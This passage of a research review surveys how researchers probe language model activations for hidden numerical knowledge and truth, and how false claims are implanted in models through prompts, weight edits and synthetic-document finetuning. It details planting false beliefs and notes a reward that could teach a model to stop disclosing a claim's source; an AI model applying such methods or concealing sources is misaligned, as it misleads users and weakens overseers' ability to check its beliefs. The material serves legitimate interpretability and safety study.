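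Less obvious cues can have the same effect. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that features such as length and negation predict the answers in truthfulness benchmarks. It includes 131 pairs of statements that reverse the usual cues, with short, plain truths and long, hedged falsehoods. A judge that relied on length could predict the labels in an ordinary benchmark well without knowing which statements were true. High accuracy on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a judge can tell true statements from false ones.

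Wu and colleagues found questions on which the 16 models, taken together, did poorly but gave stable answers, with a noticeable cluster in school statistics. They label these questions "biased" and suggest that the questions trigger misconceptions the models share from training. They assign the label by splitting questions at the median for accuracy and for C3, so it identifies errors that are more stable than most. Those errors would be systematic bias only if they also leaned in one direction.

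## Do a model's internal activations hold measured values that its answers get wrong?

To look for hidden knowledge of measured values, researchers train a numerical probe and compare its estimates with what the model writes.

### Building a numerical probe

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, built probes for official statistics such as the populations of American counties. They gave the model Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences like "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". At the last word, before the model had written anything, they recorded the 4,096 numbers that make up its activations at the 25th of 32 layers. The probe's estimate for a county is

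ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b,

where the h's are the recorded activations and the w's and b are numbers that the researchers fit. They used ridge regression, which chooses the values that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₄₀₉₆²),

where yᵢ is the measured value for county i. The first term penalises wrong estimates and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the balance. The penalty is necessary because there are more weights than counties (3,142). Without it, the probe could fit any set of values exactly, even random ones. For quantities like population, researchers usually fit the logarithm, so that a few huge counties don't dominate. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) did the same when probing for the sizes of numbers in addition problems.

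The researchers then test the probe on items left out of the fitting. One common score is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average. Another is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the items in the right order and about 0 if the order is random. Rank correlation depends only on order, so a model whose figures were all exactly double the true values would still score 1. A high score can therefore show that a model has information about a quantity, but it does not rule out a uniform bias.

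A probe can also score well by learning the task itself from its training examples. Holding out individual items at random may not prevent this, because a probe trained on some of a state's counties can learn the state's typical value and apply it to the rest. Buckmann and colleagues therefore held out whole states. They also tried a prompt containing only the county's name. A probe that does equally well with that prompt is probably reading general information about the place, not the statistic requested in the full prompt.

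Two further controls use no extra prompts. One is to shuffle the measured values among the items and refit the probe. If the probe still does well on held-out items, information is leaking from the training set into the test set. The other is to predict the original values from the question's wording alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares its probes with baselines that use only the words of a query or a numerical summary of its meaning. If such a baseline does as well as the probe, the model's activations add nothing to the prediction.

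### Regional and company statistics

Buckmann and colleagues compared probes with written answers for regions of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and the European Union, and for 1,986 US-listed companies. The table gives rank correlations with the official or reported figures for some of the statistics.

| Statistic | Probe | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
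| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Share of mortgages 90 or more days overdue, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people, German districts | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | 0.62 | −0.43 |
| Total assets, US companies | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Ratio of share price to book value, US companies | 0.28 | 0.39 |

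The model's answers were about as good as the probe on common statistics, but the probe was usually much better on obscure ones. The answers' score of −0.43 on burglary is odd, because a model with no information should score about zero. The negative score means that the answers tended to rank the regions backwards, which looks more like a false association than ignorance. However, the regions belong to only 27 countries, so misjudging a few countries could explain it.

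The probe's estimates were usually not exact. For many counties, especially large ones, the model wrote the exact population, which the probe never did. For other statistics, the written answers clustered on a few values, while the probe's estimates spread out more realistically. The activations seem to contain a general impression of each place from which a probe can estimate a statistic, rather than a stored table. For companies, the prompt with only the name worked as well as the full sentence on most variables, which supports this interpretation.

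The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on correct values, unlike the model. Scoring by rank removes part of that advantage, because the probe gains nothing from learning the right scale. With only 50 training examples, the probe beat the model's written answers on nearly every statistic. But when Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on all but one of the statistics in a dataset and tested it on the one left out, it usually did worse than the model's written answers. No general direction for "a large value" worked for every statistic.

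Adding the model's own answers for the target statistic to the training data, as rough labels, improved the results. The network outperformed those answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points, even though its training data included no correct values for that statistic. Part of this gain may come from averaging out noise, because a network fitted to hundreds of inconsistent answers will smooth them.

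Letting a model reason before answering did not close the gap between answers and probes. The reasoning model QwQ 32B wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the model it was built from. It did much better on the three county statistics where the original model was weakest, but showed no consistent improvement overall. On most statistics, a probe on the original model's activations still did better than either model's answers.

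### Chemical elements

A probe can read a value from a model's activations, but the model may not use the part of them that holds it. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) tested whether the model does by changing the activations. They chose the first 50 chemical elements because models know their properties well, so the experiment is about how models store correct values, not whether they also store values that their answers get wrong.

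Linear probes could read properties such as atomic number and atomic mass from the middle layers of Llama models, which did not yet give much probability to the right answer. Up to the middle layers, a probe could read an element's group (its column in the periodic table) as well when the prompt asked for the atomic number as when it asked for the group. In later layers, the probe's accuracy fell sharply when the prompt asked for the atomic number, apparently because the model was dropping information that it didn't need for the next word. A researcher who probes only the last layers could therefore miss a value that the model had retrieved earlier.

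Lei and Cooper then asked what shape the elements form in activation space. One candidate was a widening spiral with coordinates

(r cos θ, r sin θ, r), where θ = 2π × group ÷ 18

and r is the atomic number. Magnesium, with atomic number 12 and group 2, has an angle of 40° and sits at (9.2, 7.7, 12). Each row of the periodic table makes one turn, so elements in the same column line up at the same angle.

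To test a shape, they predicted an element's activations from its position on the shape and the activations of the other elements. They inserted the prediction into layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using a prompt that mentioned only an unnamed "element". With the spiral, the model gave an atomic number within 2 of the right one for 72% of elements, compared with 38% for a straight line ordered by atomic number. Shuffling the atomic numbers along the line reduced its score to 10%, which is what random guesses between 1 and 50 would score.

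These results are good evidence that the model uses the inserted information, but weaker evidence for a spiral in particular. The straight line had a higher R² (0.89 against 0.82), and the same spiral still scored 48% when the prompt was about plain numbers, which have no groups.

Lei and Cooper estimated the internal representations that would make the model output each number from 1 to 50. A linear formula could recover the numbers from these representations with an R² of 0.98. This slight departure from linearity may cause small errors in even a good probe's estimates, so such errors do not mean that the model has the wrong value.

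### Materials and molecules

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) made a fairer comparison by training both the probes and the models on the correct values. They tested 25 models on materials tasks and probed three, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, after fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task). Two tasks had numerical answers, the band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current) and the dielectric constant (how strongly a material responds to an electric field). The target values came from quantum-mechanical calculations in the Materials Project, not from laboratory measurements.

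In all three models, probes on the middle layers predicted the band gap at least as well as the fine-tuned models' written answers did. Venugopal and colleagues call this the "LLM head bottleneck", after the final part of the model, which turns activations into words. The written answers were fairly good, with a typical error of 0.96 electronvolts for Llama 3 8B and 0.90 for Mistral 7B. So a fine-tuned model's written answers express most of what a probe can find about the band gap.

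For the dielectric constant, the probes were much worse than the written answers, with a typical error of 6 to 7 compared with 2.3. They could read ordinary values but failed on unusually high ones. For materials within half a standard deviation of the average, the probe's error was 0.9 times that of the written answers for Llama 2, 1.3 times for Mistral and 1.6 times for Llama 3. Including materials up to three standard deviations away raised these ratios to between 2.4 and 3.8. The smaller dataset, with 4,870 compounds instead of the 38,644 for band gap, mattered less. When Venugopal and colleagues thinned the band gap data until they were equally sparse and similarly distributed, the probes still matched the written answers.

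Before fine-tuning, the models often gave nearly the same wrong number in ten repeated runs.

Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, fitted ridge regression probes to Qwen3-4B's activations for 1,000 molecules, each written in nine chemical notations. For two of the target properties, the model's written estimates had a much higher rank correlation with the correct values than the probes' estimates did in every notation. These properties were logP, which describes whether a molecule dissolves more readily in fat or in water, and polar surface area, which affects how easily it crosses cell membranes.

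The probes did best on MolJSON, a format that lists every atom and bond and that appeared after Qwen3-4B's release. But when the model reasoned about polar surface area, its answers had the lowest correlation of the nine notations when molecules were written in MolJSON, at 0.40, compared with 0.72 for a variant of the common SMILES notation.

Raja and colleagues suggest that the model works out these properties while it writes, instead of storing them in a form that a linear probe can read. This is plausible, since both properties can be calculated from a molecule's structure and the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The answers were scored on a smaller set of 200 molecules, which were more complex, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the probe's. Still, a probe's failure to find a value is weak evidence that the model cannot produce it.

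### The Inside-Out experiment

Showing that a model has hidden knowledge requires applying the same measure to its activations and its outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define such a measure by ranking. For one question, they take a set of plausible answers, some correct and some not, and score each answer by some method. The degree of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

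A model has full knowledge of a fact under a given scoring method if K = 1. The definition averages K over different wordings of the question, though the experiment used only one wording. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some scoring method that uses its activations gives a higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

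Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model judge which were correct, and added the correct answer by hand if it was not among the samples. They then scored each answer in four ways. Three used only output probabilities: the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth used a linear probe on the model's internal activations, trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This probe is similar to the truth directions in the next section.

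One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones made eight correct-incorrect pairs to rank. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, and ranking by these probabilities got three pairs right, so K was 0.375. Asking whether each answer was true got five right, and the probe got all eight. However, the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465 of being correct, so all six answers scored below 0.5.

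The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its score was 40% higher than that of the best other method, as it would be with a probe score of 0.7 and an output score of 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. This is hard to explain if the probe simply favours answers the model is likely to write. The correct answers in the probe's training examples were mostly the model's first choices, so a probe that had learned to favour likely answers would have ranked an answer the model never wrote near the bottom.

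Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the models' usual answers to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The 40% figure also depends on which output methods the researchers tried, because a better way of asking the models would narrow the gap.

### What a gap may mean

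A probe may recover a measured value more accurately than the model's answers do because the model encodes the value but fails to express it, because the probe relies on a related feature, or because tuning has trained the model not to give the value. These explanations predict different results when the researcher changes something other than the probe.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
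|---|---|---|
| Failure of expression | Change how the model answers, without giving it new facts | The correct value appears in its answers |
| Related feature | Use items for which the feature and the value point in different directions | The probe's estimates follow the feature |
| Suppression | Compare the model before and after tuning | The probe does equally well on both, but the answers get worse |

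Models most clearly fail to express what they represent when the question already contains all the information. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven small models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50% to 70% correctly, while linear probes on their activations reached 93.5% to 98.9%. Two of the models almost always picked the second number. Fine-tuning on such questions removed about four fifths of the errors, which suggests that the models had mainly lacked training in using what they represented. This evidence is not conclusive, because fine-tuning can also teach a model to make the comparison.

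Changing only the context avoids that problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the text leading up to each fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reproduced 95% to 98% of the facts. When asked direct and reversed questions without being allowed to reason first, they failed on 25% to 33%. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts that they could reproduce but not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that appears hidden may be of this kind, in which case a questioner could obtain it without examining the model's activations.

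*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model an even smaller hint, the first token of the answer, and lets it finish. Because a model might complete any plausible beginning, the paper also supplies incorrect first tokens that were equally probable beforehand as a control. Researchers with access to the activations can test expression without a hint. *Before the Word* (2026) describes earlier work on questions that need two steps of recall, in which copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of wrong answers. The copied activations came from the model itself, so the corrections did not depend on outside facts.

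The economic probes are the most likely to rely on related features. A probe for overdue mortgages might detect how poor a county is, which would rank counties well without any information about mortgages. Poor counties with few overdue mortgages would be a useful test. Buckmann and colleagues ran a similar test by training probes on whole states and applying them to counties. This worked for most statistics, but the Llama probe for population ranked the counties worse than chance, so whatever it had detected in the states did not measure county population. Adding activations to the other published statistics also reduced the error in filling in missing county figures by an average of 14%. The activations therefore contain more than a summary of those statistics, although the extra information could still be indirect.

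There is less evidence for suppression. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that tuning models not to make up facts may also have made them less willing to offer educated guesses. All four models in their main comparison had already undergone such tuning, so the results cannot confirm this. Testing it would require asking the same questions and using the same kind of probe on versions of one model from before and after tuning. If tuning suppressed mainly high values, or mainly low ones, the written errors would lean in one direction while the probe's errors would not, so comparing the two can also help diagnose bias.

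## How can researchers tell whether a model takes a scientific claim to be true?

A model can answer that gravity weakens with the square of distance whether it takes the law to be true or only repeats words that often occur together in its training text. To tell these cases apart, some researchers search the model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Others train a model to accept a false claim, then check how the claim affects its other answers.

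### Fitting a truth direction

A truth probe works like the numerical probes for populations or band gaps, but it estimates the probability that a statement is true instead of a quantity. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted such probes to statements like "The city of Paris is in France", each labelled true or false. They recorded the activations at the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. From these they subtracted the average over all the training statements, which left a list of numbers h for each statement. They then found the weights w that best matched the labels in the formula

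P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w·h)).

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, weighted by w. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The weights w are the truth direction, and each layer has its own.

Researchers usually score a truth probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly.

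A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might build a truth direction from any activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the trained weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. On new statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights, compared with 1.0 with the trained ones. The direction therefore comes from the model's training rather than from the probe.

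A direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones may still represent something other than truth. In a set of statements about which country a city is in, the true statements are also the ones whose two names often occur together in text. Researchers can use negation to separate the two properties. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, even though "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

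### Why studies of truth directions disagree

Poulis and colleagues ran the negation test at every layer of several models, and concentrated on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain statements about cities classified other plain statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

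The researchers also separated the difference between true and false statements into a part that reverses when the sentence contains "not" and a part that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing part explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the constant part about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in later layers the constant part explained more than the reversing part. The early layers seem to represent whether the city and the country match, before the model has processed how "not" changes the sentence's meaning.

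Bao and colleagues applied the negation test to eight Llama models on six topics, including cities, inventors and the symbols of chemical elements. Probes trained on plain statements failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B and on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The researchers concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

That conclusion depends on two choices. They set a low bar for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. They also probed each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two parts still evenly balanced in the tuned version of the same model. Some of the smaller models' apparent inconsistency may therefore come from probing them at too early a layer.

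Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic result, but they were probing for something else. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's activations at the end of it. They then compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

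For Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs had a similarity below 0.5. "Orthogonal" slightly overstates this, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Most probes did much worse on other datasets than on their own, and a probe trained on the other six datasets together still did worse than one trained on the target dataset. However, probes for three datasets of factual questions did transfer to one another, which matters for scientific facts.

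A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is right may be detecting the model's uncertainty or the question's difficulty, which need not look the same in arithmetic and in biology. So Azizian and colleagues' result does not rule out a shared direction for statements that the model merely reads. But Poulis and colleagues found limits there too. Truth became readable much later in the network when the model had to calculate ("37 + 15 = 52") or count how many cities in a list were in Germany. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction.

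To find out whether a model takes a law of physics to be true, researchers should train a probe on statements of a similar kind and difficulty, rather than reuse one trained on statements about capital cities. They should also test the probe on negations of the training statements and check it at several layers of the model.

### Reading a probe's output as a credence

A truth probe gives a number between 0 and 1, which might be read as the model's credence. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) checked whether such numbers follow the rules of probability. They used 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, and statements about the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the definitions of words.

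Their probes sorted statements into true, false and neither. The last group contained statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", on which a model should have no opinion. They then took pairs of statements, A and B, and also probed the sentence "Given B, A". In the logic they adopted, this sentence is neither true nor false if B is false, and otherwise has the same status as A. It can be true only if A is true, so coherent credences must satisfy

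P("Given B, A" is true) ≤ P(A is true),

along with three similar conditions. (This differs from an ordinary conditional probability, which can exceed the probability of A when B is evidence for it.) If a probe gives a probability of 0.80 to the claim that pentobarbital treats insomnia, it must not give 0.86 to the same claim after "Given" and some other statement about drugs.

In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs met all four conditions exactly. Because even a tiny violation counts as a failure, Dies and colleagues also calculated the smallest adjustment that would make each pair coherent. Each pair involves nine probabilities, three for A, three for B and three for the conditional sentence. The median adjustment per probability was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for definitions.

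Errors of 2 to 6 percentage points are small enough for the readings to serve as rough credences, but they are weaker evidence that the models themselves have coherent credences. The researchers trained the probe for conditional sentences on labels that follow the same logic as the test, so a probe that learned its labels well would give nearly coherent readings whatever the model's internal states were. Dies and colleagues call the numbers estimates of support in the model's representations, not observations of a credence that the model definitely has.

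They did find some connection between stability and behaviour. For each claim A that the probe classed as true, they took the statements B that the model did not reject, and measured stability as the share for which "Given B, A" kept enough support to count as believed. Average stability was typically 0.88 for claims about cities but only 0.71 for claims about drugs. They then paired claims with equal probabilities but different stabilities, and had a user challenge the model's answer three times. On average, the model's support moved more for the less stable claims in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was clearly different from zero in only 11 of these. Stability therefore gives some indication of which answers will shift under pressure, but it is a weak guide to any single answer.

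### Implanting a false claim

Nobody knows exactly which texts a model learned an ordinary scientific claim from, or how many texts contradicted it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false claims in models and measuring how deeply the models came to hold them. Most of the experiments implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

For every claim, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, because a claim alone leaves too much unspecified. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, planets on circular orbits would follow T = a² instead of T² = a³. If Earth's year stayed the same, Jupiter's would last 27.1 Earth years instead of 11.9. A model that accepts the new law must either accept the longer year too or suppose that something else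 keeps the planets' orbital periods unchanged. The description can specify details like these.

The researchers grouped the claims into four classes by how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
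| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

Researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. The simplest was prompting. Another model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers used the set that worked best.

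The second was to edit the model's weights directly with AlphaEdit, which replaces one association with another, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. Such methods handle only short, simple sentences, so the researchers had to break each description into many separate edits.

In the third, synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The web pages, together with a marker at the start of each synthetic document, stopped the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

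The model usually began to accept a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. It didn't seem to matter whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. A notice at the top of each document saying that the document was false also made little difference, except for egregious claims. The model could recognise the notice when asked about it, but training on the documents still changed its answers.

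### From cake temperatures to bakery budgets

Slocum and colleagues first measure generality, which is whether the model uses the claim where nobody has mentioned it. A model that had absorbed the claim about cakes should put 450°F into the code for a smart oven. It should also give different advice about heat safety in commercial bakeries, and a different estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

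Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tasks, except with egregious claims, while direct editing did poorly. The variety of the documents mattered. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but based them on more distinct ideas, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it applied the claim much more often to indirect ones. Repetition is apparently enough to teach a model to recite a claim, but the model needs to see the claim used in different settings to reason with it.

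### Challenging the claim

The second measure is robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text stating the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

One of the implanted claims was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model gave the true result, but the model trained on documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Claims implanted by prompting or direct editing typically did not survive such challenges, while those implanted by documents mostly did, except for some egregiously false ones.

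Longer reasoning also rarely led a model to abandon implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six in the reasoning model Qwen3 32B and had it reason at increasing length, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning mentioned that baking at 350°F was common advice, but it still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that training in reasoning does not reward models for questioning claims they already hold, so a model trained differently might behave differently.

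A model might also stick to a false claim because it is playing along. To test this, the researchers told a copy that had not been trained on the documents to pretend the claim was true. They then placed this copy and the document-trained model in situations where acting on the claim would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the pretending model used the false claim much less often than the document-trained model, which is good evidence against simple role-play for those two classes.

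### Looking inside the trained model

For the third measure, internal representation, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and its true counterpart as false. Both prompting and synthetic documents succeeded on most claims that were not egregious.

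The probe had scored the prompted models' claims much like established facts, but the models stopped asserting them under pressure. An ordinary truth probe can therefore label a claim "true" when the model treats it as true only for the length of a conversation.

The researchers also built a harder test, designed to make the probe detect the implanted claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and left 20 other topics unaltered. They then trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Among those implanted with documents, it missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

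A probe may detect an implanted claim even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used to implant claims contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could pick up traces of that style. Including true claims implanted in the same way only partly guards against this, because documents about false claims may express more surprise than documents about true ones.

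### The inverse-cube law

The results were most mixed for the law of gravity. After training on synthetic documents, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. The law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, even though those questions did not mention gravity. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with it, the model correctly identified the law as false.

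The model has no stable belief in inverse-cube gravity, because its answers change with the request. It does not simply disbelieve the claim either, since it would get a homework problem wrong.

One explanation is that the training added a new habit for physics problems and left the model's original knowledge in place. Another is that the request pushed the model towards its answer. In the version that Slocum and colleagues print, the user tells the model that the text comes from a different model with some false beliefs. This implies that the text contains an error, and a strange law of gravity is the obvious candidate.

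To help decide between these explanations, the tester could run a control by making the same request about a text that states the correct, inverse-square law. If the model also called that law false, it would just be obeying the request. If it called only the inverse-cube law false, the original knowledge would still have to be there.

Other results for egregious claims favour the first explanation. When the researchers put the full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side and asked which was correct, models trained on documents did not reliably choose the false one. The researchers marked neither text as mistaken, so the wording of the request is a less likely cause.

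### Claims supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for every set of claims. To avoid this, a follow-up study by Sutradhar and Roger (2026), *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false claims, and put each document's claim in the tag before the document. They then put new claims in the tag and asked the model related questions.

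An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the claim and never cited the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3 8B met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points.

These test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% with 100 training claims to about 60% with 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, also went along with the claims about 90% of the time, but mostly by following the tag. It usually mentioned where the claims came from, so its belief rate stayed at or below 20%.

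The new method came close to ordinary synthetic document finetuning on some indirect questions, but the trained model was less likely to maintain the claims when challenged. In one test on 80 claims, after a user questioned its answer twice, the trained model still asserted the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the figure to 55%. However, they point out that the reward could teach the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes.

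Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words were similar to "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after the original model had read a false claim in the tag, the average count was 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true claim. In the trained model the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens no longer showed any sign that the model was treating the false claim differently.

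Part of that change was unrelated to the tag. When the researchers put other false statements in the prompt without a tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained models. The training seems to have made the models less likely to register falsehoods in their prompts in general.

Ordinary synthetic document finetuning had a similar side effect. The researchers asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model assigned an average probability of 0.008 that they were real. The average was 0.343 for models trained on documents about a single false claim and 0.116 for the model trained to accept tagged claims. A model that accepts an implanted claim may therefore be more likely to accept false claims in general, which would make it a less faithful stand-in for a model that learned a false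 claim in ordinary pretraining.

### What a change of context can hide

These experiments show that training can make a model apply a false claim in unrelated tasks and defend it against objections, and that a probe then cannot distinguish the claim from a known truth. The effect was strongest for plausible claims about particular events. This is as close to belief as these tests can detect. A wrong scientific claim could therefore become just as well established in a model if its training text was consistently wrong.

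The tests also show why no single measure is enough. The prompted models used their claims in new tasks and passed an ordinary truth probe, but dropped the claims when challenged. The gravity model would have appeared to believe its claim if the researchers had given it only physics problems.

It is harder to tell what a model believed before a tester challenged it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can sometimes change a model's beliefs instead of making it say something it takes to be false. If so, a model that contradicts itself between two conversations may be sincere in both. The request to find an error might have revealed the gravity model's existing belief in the inverse-square law or created that belief.

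Slocum and colleagues gave models trained on false claims a web search tool that returned a detailed account of the truth, and most of the models' support for the false claims disappeared. They also tested the original model, which had not been trained on the false claims. When the tool gave it a detailed account of the false version, it changed its previously correct answers to a similar extent for most classes of claim. Giving up a claim after reading a contrary document therefore shows only that a model defers to documents, and the model may still have taken the claim to be true beforehand.

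Repeating a question in many contexts reduces the problem, because a claim the model makes in all of them does not depend on any one. Some of the problem remains, because every question has a context and none is neutral enough to reveal what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think the matter may be underdetermined for current models, meaning that no fact about the model determines which of two conflicting claims it believes. For the gravity model, the evidence shows at most which law it uses for which kind of request.

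## Does predicting measurements well show that a model has learned the law behind them?

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position years in advance because he had worked out the shape and timing of its orbit, but he could not explain what kept it there. Isaac Newton explained the same orbits by a force that weakens with the square of distance. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that Newton's law also applies to cannonballs, tides and satellites. The two theories are hard to tell apart from predicted planetary positions alone, but the difference appears when there is a new kind of problem to solve.

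A neural network that predicts measurements well might have learned the underlying law or only a pattern that fits the data. Researchers try to tell which by giving the network a new task or by examining its activations, and the two methods have produced conflicting results.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on new tasks. A small set of examples never determines what to predict in other cases, so every learning system has to favour some patterns over others. These preferences are called its inductive bias. A model that has learned a law should favour patterns that depend on the quantities in the law.

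The MIT article illustrates the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads, which calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The model receives the calls, and the state it should keep track of is the frog's position. If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave it on the second. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next call and then tested them as follows:

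1. Label each pad 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the frog's final pad.
3. Record which labels the copy gives to new sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in total.

The examples may leave some pads unlabelled, so the test does not measure accuracy. It measures whether the model's labels depend on the pad, using two scores:

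R-IB = P(same label | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same label | different states)

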